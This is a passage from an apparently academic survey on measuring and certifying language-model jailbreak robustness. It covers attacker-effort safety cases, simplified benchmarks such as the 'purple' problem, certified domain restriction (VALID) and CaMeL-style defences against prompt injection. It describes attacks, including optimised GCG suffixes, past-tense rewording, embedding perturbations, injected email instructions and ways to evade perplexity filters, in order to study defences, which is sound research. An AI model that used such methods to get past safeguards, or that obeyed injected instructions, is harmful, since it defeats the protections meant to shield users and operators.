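Whether seven hours of attacker effort makes a system safe enough depends on who the attackers are. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone making a safety case based on attacker effort would first list the kinds of attacker, such as curious hobbyists, a lone would-be poisoner or a state laboratory. For each kind, they would estimate the number of people, their skills and the time they are willing to spend. They would then use the test result to estimate how long such people would need, and argue that few enough of them would succeed.

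Let a group have $n$ members who each give up after $h$ hours, and let $m$ be the average time that such a person needs to find a universal jailbreak. If success comes at a constant rate, the expected number of successes is

$$n\,\big(1 - e^{-h/m}\big).$$

Again with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 hobbyists would each need 200 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and each gives up after 20. The model is still not safe from them, because each has a 9.5% chance of success, so about 95 of them would find a jailbreak. If they all start at once, the first success comes after about 12 minutes on average. A safety case has to account for the fastest attacker in a large group, and for what happens if that person shares the result.

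The figure is more useful for small groups that can't share. A lone attacker with the same 20 hours would fail 90% of the time. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, which would make failure even more likely. But AISI doesn't say how much longer, and the argument depends heavily on that number.

Other safeguards can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI describes systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and a process for reproducing and fixing reported jailbreaks. If a developer usually closes an account after two hours of suspicious activity, a seven-hour search is harder than its length implies, because the attacker would usually lose the account before finishing. Fewer people can use a shared jailbreak if the developer fixes it within a day. A safety case would need evidence that both safeguards work this quickly,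 which a bounty can't easily provide when participants can attack without risking a ban.

It must also be clear whether the claim covers one model or every model an attacker could use. Timm and colleagues point out that someone stopped by one model can try another. The cost to a chemical attacker is therefore the lowest price among all sufficiently capable models, which is \$102 in their table, however well Claude Fable 5 resists. Anthropic could still truthfully argue that its own model adds little to the danger, but that would not show that chemical attackers in general face a high barrier.

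Finally, such a claim holds only for a limited time. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen fast, so less protected models catch up. It sees strong safeguards mainly as a way to give governments and companies time to prepare for others having the same capability.

### Do two laboratories' hours measure the same thing?

At present they don't, because the testers don't even agree on what they are timing.

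| Tester | What counts as success | What the effort figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | At least 75% of 72 requests in one domain | Price of queries |
| Cunningham and colleagues | More than five of eight questions for "high-risk", all eight for the strictest result | The finder's own hours, and separately everyone's recorded hours |
| AISI | Reliable answers across a domain, nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model | Working time of its experts, who have their own tools |

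The quality of the answers matters as much as their number. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. A laboratory that accepts any detailed answer would record a success in both cases, and probably sooner than one that checks accuracy. Timm and colleagues don't check accuracy directly, but they cite recent work finding that the loss of accuracy shrinks as models improve.

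Attackers also differ in how much they know at the start. AISI has attacked leading models for years, and its staff bring a private collection of methods to each new test. Someone who joins a bounty for the first time may spend 30 hours rediscovering what an AISI expert already knows. A defence that takes AISI seven hours to break could therefore be stronger than one that takes 30 hours to break in a bounty programme.

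Comparisons within one team are much more reliable. When the same people need 10 minutes to break a model in one domain and 5 hours in another, differences in skill and tools mostly cancel out. Two laboratories could compare their results by both attacking an agreed reference system, using the same requests and judge. Suppose one team needs 4 hours to break the reference and 12 to break a new model, while the other needs 10 and 30. Their hours differ, but both find the new model three times as hard to break.

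The ratio would still depend on the attackers' specialities, since a team good at encodings and a team good at role-play may find different models hard to break. The reference system would also get easier for a team each time they attacked it, because they would remember what worked.

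## Would a deliberately simplified problem serve as a common yardstick?

Two laboratories that can't agree on which requests to test, how to judge the responses or how many hours to allow for an attack could still compare results on a simpler problem that leaves out most of those choices. Image researchers have done this for years by limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255 of its full range.

### The record of the image yardstick

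RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly after an attacker alters them within the limit. Its best-documented table uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and also records the result of any stronger attack that somebody runs later. The table below starts with a model with no defence, then lists the best model from each year in which a new record was set.

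| Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In early April 2026, the model from 2024 was still in first place, and no entry was more recent. Progress may have stopped, or people may only have stopped submitting models.

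Nobody can draw up a table like this for jailbreaks. The table shows that the loss of ordinary accuracy from adding a defence fell from 7.6 points in 2018 to 1.1 points in 2024. Gains in robust accuracy also slowed, from 22 points between 2018 and 2020 to only 8 in the next four years, even though the latest record holder trained on 300 million extra synthetic pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model in RobustBench reached only 42.66% robust accuracy.

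A precise limit also makes certificates possible. One model from 2020 is proven to label at least 32.24% of the test pictures correctly under any attack within the limit. It labeled 32.64% correctly under the attacks that were tried, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.4-point range. Making the proof possible greatly reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, to 44.73%.

Outsiders can also easily correct inflated claims. Another 2024 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. A 2021 model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also used pictures altered to fool the model it was based on. A computer can check that no pixel changed by more than 8/255, so nobody had to argue about whether the new attacks were fair.

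The leaderboard achieves this partly by limiting which models can enter. In 2020, RobustBench explained that it restricted the models because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised. Schwinn and colleagues write that such leaderboards prohibit defences that are hard to evaluate, such as those that use randomness. The same rule for language models would exclude SmoothLLM, which changes characters at random.

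### Was it the right problem?

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences, published by 2018, that followed nearly the same rules. But they found no real product for which undetectable changes were the right limit, and the scenarios that the papers used as motivation were weak. In a common one, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

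Researchers also applied the rules to problems they didn't fit. Two of the papers defended malware detectors against attackers who change only a few of the features that the detector extracts from a program. Real attackers can rewrite the program however they like, as long as it still does its damage.

Agreed rules didn't guarantee careful tests either. Gilmer and colleagues cite re-tests in which 18 published defences turned out weaker than their inventors had reported. They also noticed papers that reported more robustness against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. Giving an attacker more power can't make a defence more robust, so such results are a sign that the tests were incomplete.

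Boreiko and colleagues credit the agreed limit with significant progress, but say that it "stymied" work on threat models based on a property of the input, such as its fluency. They make this claim in one sentence, without evidence. The claim fits a remark in the 2025 version of Rando and colleagues' paper that the vast majority of research stayed on the narrow $\ell_p$-ball problem, while unrestricted attacks received only some study. But unrestricted attacks might have been unpopular anyway, because a person has to look at every altered picture.

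Rando and colleagues call even this simple problem "largely unsolved", and the leaderboard supports them. After years of work on tiny pictures in ten classes, the best model still gets about 26% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong under attack, compared with 6% without an attack. The problem can still have been a good yardstick, because without it nobody would know how slow progress was.

### Simplifying the input or the goal

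A jailbreak test needs a set of permitted inputs and a way to tell whether the attack succeeded. Each of the main proposals for a simpler problem changes only one of these.

| Proposal | Permitted inputs | The attack succeeds if | What is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prefix or bounded edit | A given harmful request with a fixed number of tokens in front, or with a few words changed | A judge finds the answer harmful | Input |
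| Bounded change to input vectors | Vectors close to those of a given harmful request | A judge finds the answer harmful | Input |
| Forbidden word | Any text | The answer contains the word | Goal |
| Hidden key | Any text | The model reveals the key | Goal |
| Single harm | Any text | The answer contains, for example, a slur | Goal |

The significance of a failure depends on how the simple problem relates to the real one. A defence that fails against short prefixes also fails against real attackers, because they can use short prefixes too. Passing the simple test proves much less, as with the image yardstick.

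Suppose a simplified problem replaces $H$, the set of harmful answers, with $H'$, a new set of forbidden answers. If $H'$ is a subset of $H$, every prompt is at least as likely to produce an answer in $H$ as one in $H'$. A model that should never use slurs but does so under attack has therefore failed at part of the original task. But most texts that contain the word "purple" are harmless, and so is a made-up key, so producing either one doesn't directly show a failure at the original task, and any lesson about jailbreaks rests on analogy.

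### Short prefixes and small edits

Rando and colleagues mention fixed-length prefixes and bounded changes to a sentence as problems the field could have defined, but they don't propose a particular length or number of changes. The certificates for bounded suffixes discussed earlier show that this kind of limit allows proofs.

A very tight limit would let a tester try every permitted input, which the image yardstick does not allow. Suppose a request has 15 tokens, the vocabulary has 32,000, and the attacker may replace one token. That gives about $15 \times 32{,}000 = 480{,}000$ variants. Generating a 250-token answer to each with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, or some 30 times what PRS typically used per request under the fluency limit. This is practical for a small set of requests. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the tester learns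 the model's exact risk, apart from the judge's mistakes. With two replaced tokens there are about $10^{11}$ variants, which is too many to try.

However, simplifying the input does not make the answers easier to judge, and the judge's mistakes would be a serious problem here. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would still report about 48 false successes for every request, and people would have to check those by hand.

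### A model that must never write "purple"

The best-tested of the simpler goals comes from Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They split a defence into two steps, defining which outputs are unsafe and enforcing that definition. To study enforcement alone, they chose an unambiguous definition, under which an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the string "purple" or "Purple".

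This removes the difficulty with prompts that ask the model to repeat something. If a user asks the model to repeat the word "purple" and it does, the model has failed, and nobody has to decide whether the attack was trivial.

Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make. They kept 285 for testing and used most of the rest to train three 7-billion-parameter models to answer without it. The attacker had full access to the weights and knew the defence. The table gives the share of answers that avoided the word, so higher is better for the defender.

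| Defence and attack | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, ordinary questions | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Trained to avoid the word, ordinary questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same models, with GCG suffixes | at most 3.5% | at most 3.5% | at most 3.5% |
| Trained further on ten such suffixes, tested on ten others | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same models, with suffixes optimised against them | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% |

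A reader who stopped after the second or fourth row would think the problem was solved. The fourth row is particularly misleading because the ten test suffixes, though new to the models, had been optimised against earlier versions of them. The 7.7% for Llama 2 chat also needs a caveat, because that model resisted GCG surprisingly well until the researchers ran the search without the chat template used in training. An attacker who has the weights can do the same, but one using an ordinary chat service cannot.

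The defences did increase the computation needed for a successful attack, which a yardstick based only on success rates would not measure. On Llama-IT without a defence, GCG found a working suffix of 20 tokens in 100 steps. After the first round of training it needed about 100 tokens and 500 steps, and after the second about 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. Since each step also takes more computation with a longer suffix, the final search probably took around a hundred times as much computation as the first.

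Kim and colleagues then added three defences that work on the prompt. Against the best adapted attack, the share of safe answers was 10–38% with a program that paraphrases the prompt, 0–7% with examples of refusals placed before it, and 0–24% with a perplexity filter. The filter scored the prompt as a whole, so a long stretch of ordinary text could offset a short piece of gibberish. The eight-token windows that Boreiko and colleagues use are much harder to evade this way.

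Kim and colleagues say that their results cast serious doubt on whether current defences can enforce more complicated definitions. That seems plausible, but failure to block "purple" is weaker evidence about blocking instructions for explosives than it looks. The GCG search only had to make the answer begin with one particular word, whereas a useful harmful answer needs hundreds of correct ones, so the attacker's task was easier than in a real jailbreak. It may also be harder for a small model to avoid a common word that the question is meant to elicit than to refuse recognisably dangerous requests. The experiments can't show the combined effect of these differences.

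A bigger obstacle to using the forbidden word as a yardstick for whole systems is that a filter can solve the problem completely by searching the output for "purple". Any program that can test perfectly for success can also block every successful attack, at least where the attacker can't remove it. A benchmark would have to ban such filters to be useful, although they are a sensible defence for many real systems.

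Kim and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks have the same weakness. A defence that runs a benchmark's own judge on each output, and withholds whatever the judge flags, gets a perfect safety score on that benchmark even though it may not be a good defence. When they used HarmBench's judge to filter Llama 2's answers to a reading-comprehension test, it rejected 64.3% of them as harmful, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. For real harms, much of the difficulty is in defining them, which the purple problem deliberately leaves out.

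### A hidden key and a single harm

Schwinn and colleagues propose training a model to withhold a piece of information, such as a key, unless the user enters a particular secret text. The attacker has to extract that information. This test is as easy to score as the forbidden-word test, but it has a different use because the tester knows in advance that a successful input exists.

This brings back the sanity check that jailbreak tests lost. With a hidden key and no limit on the input, the true risk is 1, so the shortfall of the search is

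$$g = 1 - \text{ASR}_{\text{measured}}.$$

If an attack recovers the key from 30 models out of 100, it falls 70 percentage points short of a perfect score. The hidden key therefore measures attacks more than defences. Schwinn and colleagues want this because they assume that attacks on language models are weak mainly because good search methods are lacking, and researchers can improve those methods without settling what counts as harm.

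The problem's usefulness as a yardstick would depend heavily on how the designers hide the key. A secret text of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of about $10^{45}$ possibilities. If the model's outputs didn't show when the attacker was getting closer, finding the text would be like guessing a password, and even an excellent jailbreak search would fail. Real jailbreaks are probably easier to find, since many different prompts can work. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies could supply the models, which might make the models more like real defences, but they don't test the idea.

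They also propose benchmarks that each test one easily detected kind of harm. Their example is explicitly instructing a model to use slurs. A tester can detect slurs much more reliably than harmfulness in general, and researchers don't have to handle a wide range of toxic material. Separate benchmarks would also avoid misleading total scores. Some existing benchmarks count copyright violations as security failures, although some developers never trained their models to avoid copying. A low total score can then reflect a developer's choice rather than a weakness under attack.

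Slurs do real harm, so producing one counts against a model that is supposed to refuse. But a program that searches for slurs can also filter them out, just as with "purple". And a model could be very good at avoiding a short list of words and still explain how to make a poison, which requires no particular word.

### Distances inside the model

A language model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. An attacker with the weights can skip the text and alter these vectors directly. If $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$ of a harmful request, a natural rule would be

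$$\|\tilde{e}_i - e_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This is an $\ell_p$-ball again. The numbers vary continuously, so the attacker can follow gradients as in the image case. Schwinn and colleagues describe early work on such attacks as a step towards more efficient testing. Rando and colleagues list a related training method, in which developers make a model refuse even when its internal numbers are disturbed.

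The rule defines a distance, but $\varepsilon$ has no obvious value. An altered vector usually doesn't correspond to any token, so nobody can read it to check whether the request is still the same. The argument about failures with short prefixes doesn't carry over either. The rule permits some vectors that no typed prompt could produce, so a model might fail this test and still resist every text prompt. It might also pass the test but comply with a rewritten request whose vectors lie far outside the ball.

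Someone who has downloaded a model can carry out this attack, but someone using a chat service can't. Schwinn and colleagues note that critics call such threat models unrealistic for this reason, and they see them mostly as a tool for developing models. That seems right, since a developer can use the method to find weak points quickly without claiming that it measures the risk from users.

### The case for simpler problems

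Rando and colleagues think papers on attacks and defences can serve at least two good purposes, and that each paper should make clear which one it serves. One is to study real security problems, where showing that a widely used model gives dangerous help is valuable even if nobody can define "dangerous" exactly. Another is to advance scientific understanding. For this they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, on which researchers can measure progress and build on each other's results. They expect these sub-problems to be hard too, but argue that if researchers can't make progress on a carefully limited problem, there is little hope of progress on the broader one.

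Schwinn and colleagues make a similar case but pay more attention to who does the research. University researchers can't match companies in computing power, but they are free to criticise and can produce results that others can repeat. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want them to concentrate on open models, whose safeguards don't change during a study. They say that making even a 7-billion-parameter model robust is still an open problem. They also ask reviewers to stop rewarding papers for breaking the newest commercial model and to discourage attacks without public code.

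Cost is another reason to simplify the problem. In image research, re-tests broke more than 50 defences from leading conferences. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues doubted that the same would happen with language models, because attacks on them are slow and expensive. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences and showed that this was too pessimistic. Still, more groups could afford such work if the problem were smaller.

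### The case against

Schwinn and colleagues also set out the main objections to their own proposal, the most concrete of which concerns rewording. In 2024, researchers found that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or asking politely, was enough to jailbreak most of the leading models. Automated attacks hadn't revealed these weaknesses. People found them by studying the real problem, and might not have if they had been working on the simplified problem of keys and colours.

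This objection is weaker against some proposals than others. Changing the tense of a sentence often alters only a few words, so a problem with bounded edits would include many of these attacks, and a thorough search would find them. A problem that allows only added prefixes would exclude them, since the request itself has to stay the same. A problem based on a forbidden word would not test for this weakness, which lies in how models recognise harmful requests.

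Deployed systems also have several layers, so an attacker may have to get past a filter on the prompt, the model's own training, a filter on the answer and a system that watches for suspicious users. A simple problem usually tests only one of these layers, not how they work together. Schwinn and colleagues add that filters on prompts and answers have performed well for language models, whereas image classifiers output only a label, which gave defenders nothing to inspect. A yardstick copied too closely from image research could lead people to neglect one of the more promising defences. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems reduce harm, but they worry that outsiders can't test them properly.

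It is also uncertain whether success on a simple problem carries over to others. Schwinn and colleagues cite image classifiers that did well inside the $\ell_p$-ball but could fail when someone changed the colours, the weather in the picture or a small visible patch. But RobustBench lists studies that link $\ell_p$ robustness to better resistance against some unfamiliar changes, and to benefits outside security, such as easier interpretation. Work on the simplified image problem therefore produced some general lessons, but a high score was never good evidence that a system was safe.

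Most of these objections apply to anyone who presents a result on a simple problem as evidence of security. They are weaker against Rando and colleagues, who want such work labelled as science, but labels are easy to ignore. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to be explicit about their motives in 2018, when many papers on tiny changes to pictures were claiming to improve security. Rando and colleagues were still making much the same request in 2026.

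### Has anyone adopted one?

None of these proposals appears to have become a common yardstick by late 2026. In the 2026 version of their paper, Rando and colleagues still write that the field has largely avoided artificial limits and prefers to study real attackers. The large comparisons of that year, by He and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Timm and colleagues, all used realistic harmful requests and had a language model judge the answers.

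Rando and colleagues report one explanation, that researchers have deliberately chosen to face the full problem. Incentives probably matter too. A jailbreak of a famous chatbot attracts attention, and companies need to know about it, while few people outside the field care whether a small model can avoid the word "purple". Image researchers had less of a conflict between studying a simple problem and attracting attention, because their simple problem also produced striking demonstrations, such as two pictures that look identical but get different labels.

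## Can a defence be guaranteed against every possible input?

A proof that covered every prompt would make most of these limits unnecessary. It would have to show that no prompt draws a harmful answer with probability above the small tolerance $\eta$ introduced earlier. Nobody would then have to choose a maximum length or a fluency threshold, because the defence would hold for prompts of any length or fluency. A cap on queries would hardly matter either, because an attacker who draws $m$ answers succeeds with probability at most $m\eta$. If $\eta$ were $10^{-10}$, a million attempts would give the attacker at most a one in 10,000 chance of success.

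A guarantee against every possible input has to specify which system it covers, because a proof about a model behind a filter doesn't apply to the same model without the filter. Like any other safety test, it also needs to come with a measure of the system's usefulness.

### Why testing can't supply the proof

Testers can sample a model's answers to a single prompt to bound the probability that it answers that prompt harmfully. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate this bound with a standard statistical tool, the Clopper-Pearson interval. If 3,000 sampled answers are all harmless, for example, a tester can be 95% confident that the probability of a harmful one is below 0.1%. Nazeri and colleagues also search the model's possible answers for branches that look likely to turn harmful, which gives useful lower bounds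 on this probability even when harm is extremely rare.

But the result for one prompt doesn't apply to others, and there are far too many prompts to test them all. Testing a random sample doesn't help much, because it bounds the risk of an average prompt and the attacker will look for the worst one. Statistical certificates can also be wrong because the judge they rely on makes mistakes. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk of a model's output, but it relies on a guardrail model to classify outputs as risky.

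Another approach is to try to prove that the filter itself will reject a whole range of harmful inputs. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three filters to detect toxic text. They drew box-shaped regions around each filter's internal representations of known harmful prompts and checked whether the filter would accept any point inside. Every box contained a point that the filter accepted, so the proof failed for all three, although they had scored well in ordinary tests. Such a point may not correspond to any text that a person could type, so the failed proof does not show that an attack would work.

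### A guide model that never receives the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a bound that does hold for every prompt, for assistants with a narrow job. Their example is a health service's chatbot that somebody tries to use for help with tax fraud. Let $\mathbb{F}$ be the set of answers that the operator wants to prevent, and let $M(y \mid \tilde{x})$ be the probability that the system returns exactly the text $y$ when it receives the prompt $\tilde{x}$. An "atomic certificate" for one answer $y$ is a number $\epsilon_y$ such that

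$$\forall \tilde{x} \in V^*: \quad M(y \mid \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon_y.$$

A "domain certificate" is a single number $\epsilon$ that works for every $y$ in $\mathbb{F}$.

The system combines a capable general model $L$, which attackers may be able to manipulate, with a small guide model $G$, which the operator trains from scratch using only texts from the permitted domain. The guide assigns a probability $G(y)$ to an answer $y$ without receiving the prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to change that probability.

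When a request arrives, $L$ proposes an answer $y$ of $N_y$ tokens. The system returns it only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid \tilde{x})}{G(y)} \le k N_y,$$

where the operator chooses the threshold $k$. If the answer fails, $L$ proposes another, up to $T$ times, and then the system abstains. Emde and colleagues call this procedure VALID. The threshold grows with $N_y$ because the gap between the two models builds up token by token, so a fixed threshold would reject long answers merely for being long.

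The bound follows in two steps. Take a single attempt first. If $y$ fails the test, the system never returns it for this prompt, and its probability is 0. If $y$ passes, rearranging the test gives $L(y \mid \tilde{x}) \le 2^{kN_y} G(y)$. In both cases, one attempt returns $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN_y} G(y)$. Adding up $T$ attempts gives

$$\forall \tilde{x} \in V^*: \quad M(y \mid \tilde{x}) \le T \cdot 2^{kN_y} \cdot G(y).$$

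The right-hand side doesn't contain $\tilde{x}$, so the bound holds for gibberish, role-play and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose $k = 5$, so that $2^k = 32$, and the system makes one attempt. The table compares two invented 20-token answers using the geometric mean of their token probabilities.

| | Advice on tax fraud | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guide's probability per token | 0.001 | 0.05 |
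| Highest probability per token under $L$ that passes the test | 0.032 | 1.6, so every answer passes |
| Bound on the whole answer | $0.032^{20} \approx 10^{-30}$ | above 1, so no restriction |

Attackers normally try to make the model as likely as possible to produce the forbidden text, for example by telling it to repeat that text. This backfires under VALID, because a high $L(y \mid \tilde{x})$ makes the text fail VALID's test. An attacker has to find a prompt that keeps the forbidden answer improbable enough to pass, and the bound then limits how often that answer can appear.

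The guarantee is weak for very short answers. If the guide assigns a probability of 0.01 to the one-token answer "C", the bound is 0.32. Such a certificate would be nearly useless in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge.

### One forbidden text or a whole forbidden topic

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden text separately, but an attacker who wants a plan for tax fraud will accept any of its many wordings. Emde and colleagues note that summing the bounds over $\mathbb{F}$ would give the stronger guarantee, but that the set is too large and too hard to describe.

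The sum shows how much is missing. Let $\mathbb{F}_N$ be the forbidden answers with $N$ tokens and $G(\mathbb{F}_N)$ the probability that the guide itself would write one of them. Then

$$\Pr\big[y \in \mathbb{F}_N \mid \tilde{x}\big] \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(\mathbb{F}_N).$$

With $k = 5$ and $N = 20$, the factor $2^{kN}$ is about $10^{30}$. The bound is therefore informative only if the guide would write a forbidden answer of that length less than once in $10^{30}$ tries, which nobody can check by sampling. The true risk may be far lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

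Emde and colleagues consider an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. They suggest a domain certificate of about $10^{-9}$ for this case. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so any single forbidden text would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But a thousand forbidden texts, each at the limit, could together appear about 315 times a year.

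Nobody can list all of $\mathbb{F}$, so in practice the researchers calculate the domain certificate from a finite sample of off-topic texts. The bound is proven for each text in the sample but only extrapolated statistically to the rest of $\mathbb{F}$.

### What the certificate costs in refused answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, $L$ was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. They trained the guide on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, and then on $L$'s own answers to such questions. They took the forbidden texts from general-knowledge questions on other topics, such as geography.

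They set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of legitimate texts. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic texts then had a certificate below $10^{-10}$. In the medical test, the median off-topic text was about $10^{24}$ times less likely under the certificate than under $L$ with an ordinary prompt. This comparison probably understates the improvement, since a hostile prompt could make the text more likely under $L$.

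With $k = 5.35$, the medical system rejected 99% of off-topic texts and only 1% of legitimate ones. But a tight domain certificate needs a stricter threshold, because it depends on the worst text in the sample. To reach $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ with one attempt, the system had to reject 15% of legitimate texts.

The researchers also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical question answering. A question counted as correct only if $L$ chose the right option and VALID accepted the correct written answer.

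| Domain certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

The operator who wanted $10^{-9}$ would presumably have to choose a row near the bottom of this table and lose close to a third of the correct answers. That is a large loss for a medical service, although an abstention does less harm than a wrong answer. Allowing more attempts recovers some of the lost answers and loosens the bound only in proportion to $T$. More attempts also take more computation, but the guide adds little to it because it is much smaller than $L$.

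### Why the method suits narrow assistants

VALID works because the guide has never learned to write the forbidden texts. This is easy to arrange when the assistant is a medical chatbot and the forbidden texts are about tax fraud. A general assistant is supposed to discuss chemistry, computer security and medicine, so its guide would have to learn those subjects too. The guide would then give fairly high probabilities to dangerous answers about them, and the bound would rise above 1, as it does for the medical advice in the example.

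The same problem arises inside a narrow domain. A guide trained on medical texts may assign about the same probability to "take this with alcohol" and "don't take this with alcohol". Emde and colleagues accept that their guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They present VALID as a way to keep a model on topic, not to make its answers on that topic safe.

Withholding the prompt from the guide also has a drawback. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns but bad advice on how often to shower, and a tax chatbot's guide can't distinguish the two cases without the question. Training $L$ to repeat the question in its answer would help, since the guide's input would then include the word "shower".

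Attackers can also look for text that the guide rates too highly and tell $L$ to include it in the answer. The theorem still holds, but $G(y)$ is larger, so the guarantee is weaker. Emde and colleagues think such an attack would be difficult, because attackers usually can't inspect the guide and the guide has never learned the harmful information.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A guarantee is easier to obtain against prompt injection, because it can cover an AI agent's actions, which doesn't require judging the meaning of any text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a monitor can observe and stop every action of a running program, it can exactly enforce a policy that names the harmful actions. Naming them is difficult because the same action may be right for one task and wrong for another.

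CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, handles this by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the emails and web pages, but it can only return values, such as a date or an address. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and calls the tools.

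Suppose a user asks the agent to find a supplier's address in an email and send an invoice there. The plan has three steps: open the email, extract the address and send the invoice. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, that instruction may completely override the second model's task, but the model cannot add a step to the plan.

The attacker could still get the second model to return a false address, so that the right tool sends the invoice to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy might forbid sending confidential files to any address that came from an outside email.

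In the notation used earlier for prompt injection, the design is meant to guarantee that $\mathrm{actions}(f_\theta(u, z)) \subseteq P(u)$ for every planted text $z$, however long or strange, without relying on either model detecting an attack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) contrasts deterministic defences like this one with training methods such as StruQ, which only make an attack less likely to work.

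The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers actions, not the truth of what the agent reports. A planted sentence can still make the second model return a false summary.
- It depends on the policy. If the rules allow a harmful tool call, the interpreter will make it.
- It doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because there the attacker is the user, whose request the planning model is supposed to follow.
- It holds only where the system tracks the labels correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that such tracking rarely reaches every part of a system.

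For instance, a secret can escape through the plan itself. If the agent sends an email only when a confidential value is "yes", the email's arrival reveals the value to the recipient. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, deliberately doesn't track such leaks so that it stays usable. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some Python features kept in CaMeL's restricted version of the language make it hard to prove where information can flow.

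The separation also makes agents less useful. A user who says "do whatever my manager's email asks" wants untrusted text to choose the actions, which the design prevents. The rule against outside addresses would also block an honest supplier. When an agent keeps information between requests, text planted during one request can influence the plan for a later one. *SPA* (2026) carries the labels across requests to stop this and introduces a benchmark for such delayed attacks. Its strong enforcement again reduces usefulness on that benchmark.

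A simpler defence would clean up each prompt before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on such defences. Suppose the cleaning program leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, meaning that very similar prompts have very similar cleaned versions. A prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The program leaves those unchanged, so, because it is continuous, it must leave the borderline prompt unchanged too. Under a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises beyond the border, some clearly unsafe prompts also remain unsafe after cleaning.

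A practical defender can reject the assumption of continuity. A program that refuses suspicious prompts is not continuous, because it refuses one prompt and answers another that is nearly identical. The proof also needs a connected space of prompts, but real prompts are separate sequences of tokens with nothing in between, so a borderline prompt may not exist. The theorem doesn't imply a bound on length or computation, and it doesn't cover designs such as CaMeL that change the architecture.

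### Prompts that bring out a bad component

The best-known negative result about the model itself comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's text distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved part $\mathbb{P}_-$ and a well-behaved part $\mathbb{P}_+$:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\, \mathbb{P}_- + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathbb{P}_+.$$

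Safety training makes $\alpha$ small, but a prompt can shift the balance. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model continues in the style of the bad part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}.$$

An attacker can therefore write sentences that are much more typical of the bad part. If each sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by at least $\beta$ on average, the bad part eventually dominates, however small $\alpha$ was. To bring the model's behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad part's level (on a scale from −1 to 1), a prompt of

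$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

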